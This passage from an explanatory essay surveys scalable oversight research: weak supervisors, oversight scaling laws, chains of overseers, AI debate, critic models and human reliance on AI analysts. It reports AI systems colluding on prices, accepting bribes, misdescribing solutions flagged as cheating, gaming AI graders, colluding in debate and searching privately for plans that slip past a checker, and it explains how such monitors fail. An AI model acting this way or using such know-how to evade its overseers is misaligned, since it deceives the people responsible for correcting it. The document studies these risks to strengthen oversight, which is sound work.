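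Disclosure, another common remedy, can backfire. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games in which five AI players contributed to a common fund and a leader could fine those who gave too little. Leaders based on GPT-5.6 Luna imposed smaller fines on players who offered them bribes, even when instructed to put the group's earnings first. Publishing everyone's contributions, bribes and fines had mixed effects. When one player persistently contributed nothing and offered the leader a small bribe, publication significantly reduced the group's earnings. The other players could see what was happening but could not replace the leader. An overseer can remove a corrupt analyst, so disclosure should be more useful to her, but preventing the analyst and the system from exchanging favours would be safer.

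Rules that require proof of an agreement work poorly for AI models. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents tended to keep prices high together even when told not to collude. The researchers could also steer the agents towards collusion in their reasoning in a way that another model could not detect by reading the reasoning. The paper recommends certifying such agents on their behaviour in representative situations instead of looking for evidence of intent.

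An overseer can test an analyst on the same principle. The manager could submit the same faulty code several times, changing only the stated author, the author's record as a colleague, or what will happen to the author if the review goes badly. If the analyst's findings change, it is responding to something other than the code. To test for shared errors, she needs mistakes that the coding agent really made and that someone has since confirmed by other means, because both models might catch faults that a programmer invented.

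## Analysts weaker than the system they check

The manager could give the billing code to a small, older model or to the newest model from the company that built the coding agent. The small model is easier to trust because researchers have studied it for years and it probably can't carry out an elaborate deception. But it may be unable to follow 60,000 lines that a much stronger system wrote, and judging by Hossain and colleagues' figures, it would raise many false alarms. The newest model can follow the code, but it shares much of its training with the coding agent, so most of the manager's reasons for doubting the agent apply to it too.

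There is also some direct evidence against using analysts closely related to the model they check. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an August 2026 experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues with activation oracles, models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. The researchers built oracles from two versions of the OLMo-2 model, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation it had inherited but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word. The researchers had planted these harmless quirks, but an analyst that shares the coding agent's base model might miss a more serious fault in the same way.

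### Learning from a weaker supervisor

The best-known experiments with weak supervisors are about training a strong model, not checking one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used a weak model in place of a human supervisor to study how people might supervise systems smarter than themselves.

They trained a small model on questions with correct answers and had it answer new questions, mistakes included. They then trained a large model, the student, on the small model's answers. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it could do, which gave them a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

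gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model, since (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 0.5. If it had copied its supervisor's answers exactly, it would have recovered none of it.

Students consistently did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own predictions. Results were much poorer for predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer, the task closest to an overseer's job. No method worked consistently in every setting, and Burns and colleagues did not recommend using any of them yet.

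Their explanation is that the strong model already knows much of what it needs, so the weak model's answers only have to show it which task to do. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. Other researchers attribute the effect to the strong model's greater capacity, to constraints on its training, or to stopping the training before it absorbs the weak model's errors, as *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts. The last explanation fits a finding in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) that too much training makes the strong model copy those errors. The same paper finds that the weak model's quality limits how good the strong model can become.

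One response is to discard the supervisor's worst answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a small network that uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which answers are right. The student then trains only on the answers that seem trustworthy. *Trust Functions* reports that this nearly closes the gap.

These results are encouraging for developers, but they don't give the manager a way to check anything. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, the student answers 75 correctly, and they disagree on 35. The student must be right on 25 of those 35 and the supervisor on 10. If the manager used the supervisor as a checker and rejected every student answer it disagreed with, she would throw out 25 right answers to stop 10 wrong ones. The student is useful because it sometimes disagrees with its supervisor, and a checker with only the supervisor's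 ability would flag every such disagreement as a mistake.

Burns and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Scalable oversight tries to improve supervision, often by relying on evaluation being easier than generation, while they tried to get good behaviour where nobody can supervise reliably. Even if they succeeded completely, the manager would have a more truthful coding agent but still only the agent's own report about the refunds. She couldn't calculate the gap recovered either, because that requires the correct answers.

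The experiments may also make weak supervision look more effective than it would be with a system that surpasses people. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of human writing, so it already contained examples of people performing at the level the experimenters wanted. A system that surpasses people won't have been trained on examples of performance at its own level. It will, however, have learned a lot about how people think, and might learn to predict its human supervisor's answers more easily than GPT-4 learned to imitate a small model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that training on a judge's answers rewards an AI for agreeing with whatever the judge already believes.

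### How fast oversight weakens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured checking more directly. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to stop or catch a system that is trying to get past it. They gave every model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as system, using the Elo method from chess. The chance that the overseer wins depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

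chance = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((system's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then compared these game ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They expected general ability to make no difference below some minimum, to help steadily above it, and to stop helping once a model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the four oversight games, they fitted straight lines to the ratings and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

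| Game | What the overseer must do | How general ability affects play | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | Helps both sides, overseers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs argue | Helps the judge, not the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a short program | Helps the system more | 10.0% |
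| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Helps the overseer, hardly the system | 9.4% |

Success falls further for stronger systems. The 51.7% figure for debate is much higher than the others but barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of these debates. All four figures assume that the overseer can use a chain of intermediate models and chooses the best length for it.

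The result for Backdoor Code is less alarming than it looks, because more capable models did better by writing more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the auditor than those from weaker models. Even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half their games against the weakest auditors. However, Engels and colleagues say these backdoors were often obvious to humans, and they did not test faults spread across several files, as the manager's might be.

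I would put less weight on the role-play, because another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrated each game and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the games, it introduced a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma for the AI to manipulate. In all four games the models were following instructions to deceive or to win an argument, and many of them were of GPT-4o's generation, so the percentages are poor forecasts for the manager's analyst. The more useful finding is that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task, so she should look for a form of review in which a more capable coding agent gains little advantage.

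### Chains of overseers

If no single model is both trustworthy and capable enough, the manager might build up to one in steps. She could test a small model on code she can read, use it to vet a stronger model, and so on until she has an analyst that can follow the billing agent's work. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they calculate the whole chain's chance of success by multiplying the chances for each step.

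Longer chains make each step easier but add more steps that can fail. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, and that each point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating. The system to be checked is 800 points above the trusted model in general ability. Their formula then gives:

| Links in the chain | Chance that each link holds | Chance that all hold |
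|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

A chain of four links works best here, but it still fails two times in three. Engels and colleagues calculate that in more favourable games, a chain can raise the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%. If the system has the advantage at equal ability, a single direct check is usually best, because every added link is another contest that the overseer will probably lose.

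A chain can be much less reliable than its individual links. If five links each hold 95% of the time and fail independently, all five hold 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Ten such links all hold 60% of the time. For a five-link chain to hold 95% of the time, the manager would need each link to hold 99% of the time.

If each link fails at the same rate, the chain breaks less often when the failures are correlated. Suppose the five models share a blind spot that makes all of them fail in 4% of cases, and each also fails independently in 1% of the remaining cases. Each link still holds about 95% of the time, but the whole chain holds 91% of the time instead of 77%. A single failure is enough to break the chain, so fewer cases are lost when the failures fall on the same ones.

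The opposite is true if the manager uses the five models as backups for one another, so that a fault gets through only when all of them miss it. That happens about once in 3.2 million cases if their failures are independent, but about once in 25 if they share the blind spot. The shared blind spot would also remove this protection in a chain if she were counting on later models to notice an earlier model's mistake.

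Errors can also grow along the chain. If each model passes on a little leniency to the one it vets, the five links might succeed 95%, 93%, 91%, 89% and 87% of the time, and the whole chain 62%. Engels and colleagues tested only single links and acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors grow or shrink. Chains have done well in training. *Trust Functions* reports that passing filtered answers through successively stronger students beats training the strongest one directly, but the researchers could compare the final student with known answers. The manager can measure only the first link herself. For the fourth, she would have to rely largely on other AIs' reports that it succeeds 95% of the time.

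### Judging work that has no answer key

An overseer may also need help judging work when no test can establish its quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research, a skill an analyst might need if AI systems start choosing their own research projects.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other and was strongly confident about both scores. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about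 41%. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance and the other models could not be distinguished from chance.

High general ability did not guarantee good judgment. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this test. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar contrast in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what a user wanted.

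Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. The models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69%, much closer to the researchers' accuracy. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places, and those that changed more tended to be less accurate. An overseer who doesn't know which proposal is better can therefore ask the analyst twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat a large change as a warning sign.

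The experts' judgments are also an unreliable standard. Before discussion and filtering, they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements came from misreading, but more often the experts differed about what would work or what mattered. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little reasoning and could not search the web. Both might do better with more time. The models' low score shows that they are poor substitutes for the researchers' opinions, but it doesn't measure how often either would pick the project that turned out better.

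Models do much better when they can act on a proposal and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran the models' experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best expert on each problem to reach the same score. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher's published ones, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

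*IdeaTaste* (2026) found that AI-written proposals matched researchers' broad directions better than their concrete methods, which seems to point the other way. But it scored proposals by their similarity to what people later published, so a better method that nobody used would score badly.

### Where checking is easier than doing

These results bear on Leike and colleagues' 2018 assumption that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. If that were always true, the manager's small, trusted model could review anything the coding agent wrote.

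An analyst can clearly check formal proofs and failing tests from a system stronger than itself. Finding either may take great ingenuity, but the analyst doesn't have to repeat the search, because the proof or test contains everything needed to check it.

Comparing a claim with a record can be just as easy. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes graders that flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating. The model's explanations were convincing enough that peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders. On closer inspection, the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences mattered. Comparing two numbers takes much less ability than writing the solution, and the checker doesn't have to judge how convincing the explanation is.

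The advantage shrinks when the analyst has to report that nothing is wrong. Passing tests helps only if they cover the cases that matter, and choosing those cases may require as much understanding of the software as writing it did.

There is no quick test for a research proposal, because its value depends on experiments that nobody has run and on how useful the answer would be. A judge therefore has to predict much of what the researcher would learn by doing the work, and doing part of that work may be the easiest way to check the proposal.

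Long plans combine these difficulties. Suppose the coding agent proposes to move every customer to the new software over 18 months. An analyst can check that the first step is possible and that the budget adds up. But the tenth step depends on how customers and competitors respond to the first nine, and a rehearsal can't reproduce those responses. If the plan fails, the manager may not find out until it is too late to choose another, and she may not know whether the failure was due to the plan or bad luck.

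An agent that plans well can also search for the analyst's weak points. Suppose the analyst approves 5% of bad plans. If the agent can revise and resubmit until something passes, and each of 20 bad plans has an independent 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. An agent that can predict the analyst's verdicts could do the same search privately and submit only a plan it expects to pass. Mowshowitz writes that Astra seems very good at pursuing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which is the ability such a search would need. The manager can limit resubmissions and keep the rejected versions, but she can't limit the drafts the agent discards before she sees them.

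The manager can partly avoid choosing between the two models by giving them different jobs. The newest model searches the code for faults and must supply an input that triggers each one. The small model or a programmer then runs those inputs, so a false report wastes only a few minutes of her time. If the newest model finds no faults, or withholds those it finds, the small model has no inputs to run.

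## Analysts who argue against each other

The manager could discourage the newest model from withholding faults by having two copies of it argue against each other and rewarding whichever one persuades her. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs on contests of this kind. Each AI answers the same question, and then they take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information, and that AI wins while the other loses.

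In their example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one AI gives up because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge shouldn't stop as soon as she feels sure, because she might have felt sure of Bali at the start and of Alaska after hearing about the passport.

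Neither AI may change its answer. If Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. This rule keeps the debate to a single line of argument, so it can be short even if a full comparison of the destinations would fill a book.

The method rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, each AI does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true for a particular kind of question.

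They also use a mathematical example to show how much a limited judge could learn. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so if hers add up to 170, at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that half again, and after about ten splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures and check whether that number is prime. For primes up to a trillion, 40 splits would be enough.

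With a single debater, a judge limited to quick checks can confirm only answers that come with a short proof. Irving and colleagues proved that with two perfect debaters, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a much larger class that includes perfect play in many games. They offer this as an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to reach that limit.

### Why a copy can be a useful opponent

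Both debaters may be copies of the system the manager is trying to oversee. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play the best reply it finds, the first can answer, and so on until the game ends and the novice can count the score.

The copies have the same knowledge but opposite goals. Like the paid advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, each gains only if its side wins. If one copy of the billing agent omits a failing refund test from its report, the other knows enough to find the test and has a reason to mention it.

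A debate can also reduce how much the judge has to take on trust. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) imagine one AI defending a large code change while another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The defender traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer objects that the trace misdescribes a library function, the defender cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can now look up the version number without having to believe either AI or read the rest of the code.

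Debate works only if the dispute ends in something the overseer can check. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the judge never sees the coin. Debate also can't bring out what neither copy knows. If both take "accepted" to mean that the customer received the money, neither will question that reading. The debaters also have to actually oppose each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge. Copies may find this easier because each can predict what the other will do.

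Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training. After training, a developer can skip the debate and simply ask the AI for its answer. The manager would then be relying on a self-report again, though from an agent whose training had penalised lies that an opponent could expose. Some evidence suggests that such training helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first demonstration that models trained through debate are less likely to learn tricks for scoring well than models trained in the ordinary way on an AI's ratings. They also cite a study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved models' mathematics but taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

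### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime number example, Bob always knew which of Alice's figures was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on human debates about tricky physics questions, in which debaters often didn't know which of their opponent's claims was wrong.

They began by closing several loopholes. For example, a dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. The remedy for AI debaters is to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, since that copy doesn't know how the debate continued. Free-form debates lack such rules, which gives a dishonest debater more room to evade or confuse. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

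Barnes and Christiano could not solve what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument for a false answer where both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step fails.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, picks some number X, and argues that RSA-2048 has no factors between 1 and X and none between X and RSA-2048. At least one of these statements must be false. But an opponent who could reliably say which one could also work out the factors, and no published method can do that for a number this large.

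This argument wouldn't fool a well-informed judge, because the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is easy but finding its factors is hard. The physics arguments offered no such clue. Barnes and Christiano describe how a debater can build an argument of that kind. The debater picks a supporting claim that would probably be true if its answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that this claim proves the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to prove any answer it chooses.

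Suppose the billing agent supports "no customer is ever charged twice" with 1,000 claims about the code, one of which is false. If the judge checks 20 of them at random, she has a 2% chance of finding the false one. Otherwise she sees 20 true claims, as she would if the argument were sound. A second copy of the agent can't direct her to the false claim, because neither copy can identify it.

The judge would be much better off if the argument still held when a few claims were false. If it failed only when at least 100 of the 1,000 claims were false, a judge who checked 20 claims of a failed argument at random would find at least one false claim about 88% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can justify trust only in arguments short enough or robust enough for this kind of checking, and they believe that many important decisions can't be defended with such arguments.

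### Making the prover find the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a form of debate between two AIs, a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that claim until the judge can settle it herself. If neither AI can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

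In the billing example, an estimator that can't find the false claim can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. If mistakes are independent, the chance that all the claims are true is only 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To defend it, the prover would have to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which it can't reliably do without knowing where the flaw is.

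An honest prover with 1,000 true claims would have the same difficulty if its argument needed all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. For the billing software, the prover might offer ten tests, any five of which would show that customers aren't charged twice. If the estimator gives each test an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least five are sound is 99.99%. Lowering each estimate to 80% reduces that chance only to 99.4%.

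They prove two results:

- An honest prover can always win if it has a stable argument whose parts it can solve.
- An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, with about as much computing effort as its opponent.

When the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects true claims as well as false ones. The manager might hold back working software, but an argument too complicated to refute wouldn't lead her to release broken software.

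The proofs assume that people answer the small questions at the end correctly, that every true answer has a proof that can be broken into steps, and that training brings both AIs close to their best strategies. The subject is still changing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their main theorem that came from their definition of stability. In October 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presented a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with a stronger guarantee that holds however the opponent plays. Neither result shows that a stable argument exists for the manager's 60,000 lines.

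### Judges who can't see the text

Debate has worked best in experiments when the debaters could show the judge something it couldn't otherwise see. In the 2018 paper, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels. Two AIs argued for rival answers by choosing which pixels to reveal. They could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

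Later researchers tested debate with questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) let judges read the story for a limited time and found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges completely. Human debaters quoted passages from it, and the judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Debate helped these judges, and according to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Michael and colleagues attributed the difference to their longer debates, the judges' questions and the judges' lack of access to the story.

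*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an experiment that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single debater argues for one answer and the judge may question that debater. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The paper reports that many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent can quote the passage that a consultant leaves out.

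Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger. But debate loses much of its advantage when the judge can also read the passage the debaters are using. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, infer from this that some of the benefit comes from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge evaluate it.

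*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images, with weaker models as judges. The judges did better with debate than with a consultant who was wrong half the time. But when nothing was hidden from them, they did not consistently do better with debate than without help.

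The manager is between these two groups of judges. She can open any of the 60,000 lines but can't read them all, so an opponent that points to the right line helps her much as a quotation from a hidden story helps a judge.

### Judges who lack the knowledge

Other experiments have tested people who know little about a subject or have false beliefs about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. Each judge gave a first verdict, then spent three rounds with either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for a side chosen at random. The judges could question the AIs, which could cite scientific sources.

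Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultancy results are clearer when split by whether the AI was defending the truth.

| What the judge heard | Final verdicts that were right |
|---|---|
| One AI defending the truth | 84% |
| One AI defending a falsehood | 37% |
| Two AIs, one on each side | 70% |

The judges' dependence on a single AI's word was therefore about 47 percentage points. Adding an opponent cut the success rate of false cases from 63% to 30%, but also cut that of true cases from 84% to 70%. On these figures, a judge would do better with one AI than with a debate if that AI defended the truth more than about 70% of the time. This threshold is rough because people might treat an adviser differently if they knew it was usually right. But it fits the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where reading both sides made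 people rely less on a mostly accurate model without detectably improving their accuracy.

Debate mostly helped judges keep correct beliefs. Judges with mainstream views gave up a right answer in 22.9% of sessions with a consultant, compared with 8.6% of debate sessions. Sceptics improved under both methods, and the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

Judges were also less overconfident after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one AI. The consultancy score is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always saying 50%.

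Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific question in three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, while a single consultant made no significant difference. Judges still got more than two in five questions wrong, with only two answers to choose from. Combining several judges' verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy to 65.3%.

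Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance. These models were already right on most questions without debate, so there were more correct verdicts to overturn than mistakes to fix. When several copies of one model discussed a verdict, correct minorities gave in more often than incorrect ones. In panels of different models, incorrect minorities gave in more often.

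Letting the judge check a few facts can leave it worse off, as the title of *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* indicates. The paper describes a test in which an honest and a dishonest model debated fictional material before a smaller model that knew only part of it. One possible reason is that a dishonest debater can be accurate about everything the judge can check, then exploit the resulting trust by lying about the rest.

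### Judges who lack the skill

Elasky and colleagues studied judges who could see both the problem and the proposed answer but were worse than the debaters at solving such problems. One model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem. A critic, another instance of the same model, decided whether it agreed and explained why. After a round of rebuttals, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this setup with a form of consultancy in which the first model argued for its own solution without a critic.

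They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles correct and incorrect solutions. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 37.5 out of 100.

| Task | Debater and critic | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% and 65.2% | 14.0 |
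| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% and 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% and 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% and 28.8% | 15.7 |

The two small differences were not statistically significant. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judges' rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same.

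A large gap in problem-solving ability did not guarantee a benefit. The gap was wider in the Qwen pairing that failed than in the one that succeeded. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, a critic might supply an input that makes the program fail, and the judge could work through the program with that input. In the two pairings that failed, the judges checked much less once a critic had joined the debate, and they summarised its objection as one more opinion rather than as evidence they could check.

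This explanation is well supported but still a hypothesis, because there were only five pairings. Each judge also came from the same developer as its critic, so the results may differ when the two come from different developers.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A manager could therefore get most of the benefit by asking for one independent critique and checking it, which takes less work than a full debate. The experiment also differs from the contest Irving and colleagues proposed, because the critic was free to agree and nobody had to defend a falsehood. The experiment is better evidence for using critics than for holding long debates. The judge in the prime number example needed about ten rounds to reach something she could check, whereas a single failing input can show that a program is wrong.

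Research code rarely offers such a simple test. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, tried debate on Auditing Sabotage Bench. This benchmark shows a reviewer the code from an AI safety research project, either original or subtly sabotaged, and people find the two versions hard to tell apart. Debate gave little or no improvement over a single AI judge.

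This may be because the judge already had the code and still couldn't settle the argument. If a debater points to an unusual way of selecting the data, the judge can confirm that the code does this. But the choice may be sabotage, an honest mistake or good practice, and the debaters can argue plausibly for each. Yudelson and colleagues did not establish whether this was the cause.

They had more success without opposing sides, when they sent many agents to search the code in parallel, each for one specific form of sabotage. This method scored about 0.09 higher than the single judge on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the difference was within the noise.

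## How people use an analyst's findings

If the manager sends agents to search the billing code, they will produce a list of suspected faults, and some entries will be wrong. She then has to decide which entries to act on and how much to trust the code that no agent flagged.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an early test of such lists. Reviewers looked for faults in written answers, either unaided or with a model's criticisms. With the model's help they found more faults, including serious ones, although the largest increase was in minor faults. They also gave the answers lower ratings. The work took slightly longer, mainly because they had more criticisms to write. They edited only 15.3% of the model's criticisms they used. The criticisms may have needed little editing, or the reviewers may have accepted them without much thought, and the list of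 faults would grow in either case.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a system of models trained at OpenAI to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they also invented some bugs, which could lead reviewers into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer invented ones.

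The contractors therefore helped by removing false alarms, not by finding more bugs. Say a critic gives the manager 50 suspected bugs, of which 30 are real. A programmer who spends ten minutes on each can rule out the 20 false alarms in a little over a working day, because each report gives him something specific to check. He is much less likely to find a bug that the critic missed.

### Relying too much and too little

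An overseer over-relies on an analyst when she follows its wrong advice on a case she would have judged correctly without it. She under-relies when she rejects its right advice and gets the case wrong. Measures against one can easily increase the other. For example, a programmer told to distrust an AI critic will reject more of the faults it invented, but also some of the real faults it found.

Experimenters test for over-reliance by comparing people who had the AI's help with people who didn't, because nobody can observe what a person who had help would have decided alone. If the group with help does worse on the cases the AI got wrong, its members over-relied on the AI.

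Another useful comparison is with plain deference. Someone who accepts whatever the AI says is exactly as accurate as the AI, so if people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, their own judgment has, on average, made the verdicts less accurate.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison between different tasks. But when compared with people alone and the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

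One pair of results shows the difference clearly, because the experimenters used the same design and an equally accurate AI for both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This skill mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems they reviewed. If they are right, the manager is poorly placed to judge when to trust her analyst, because she needs one where her own judgment is weak.

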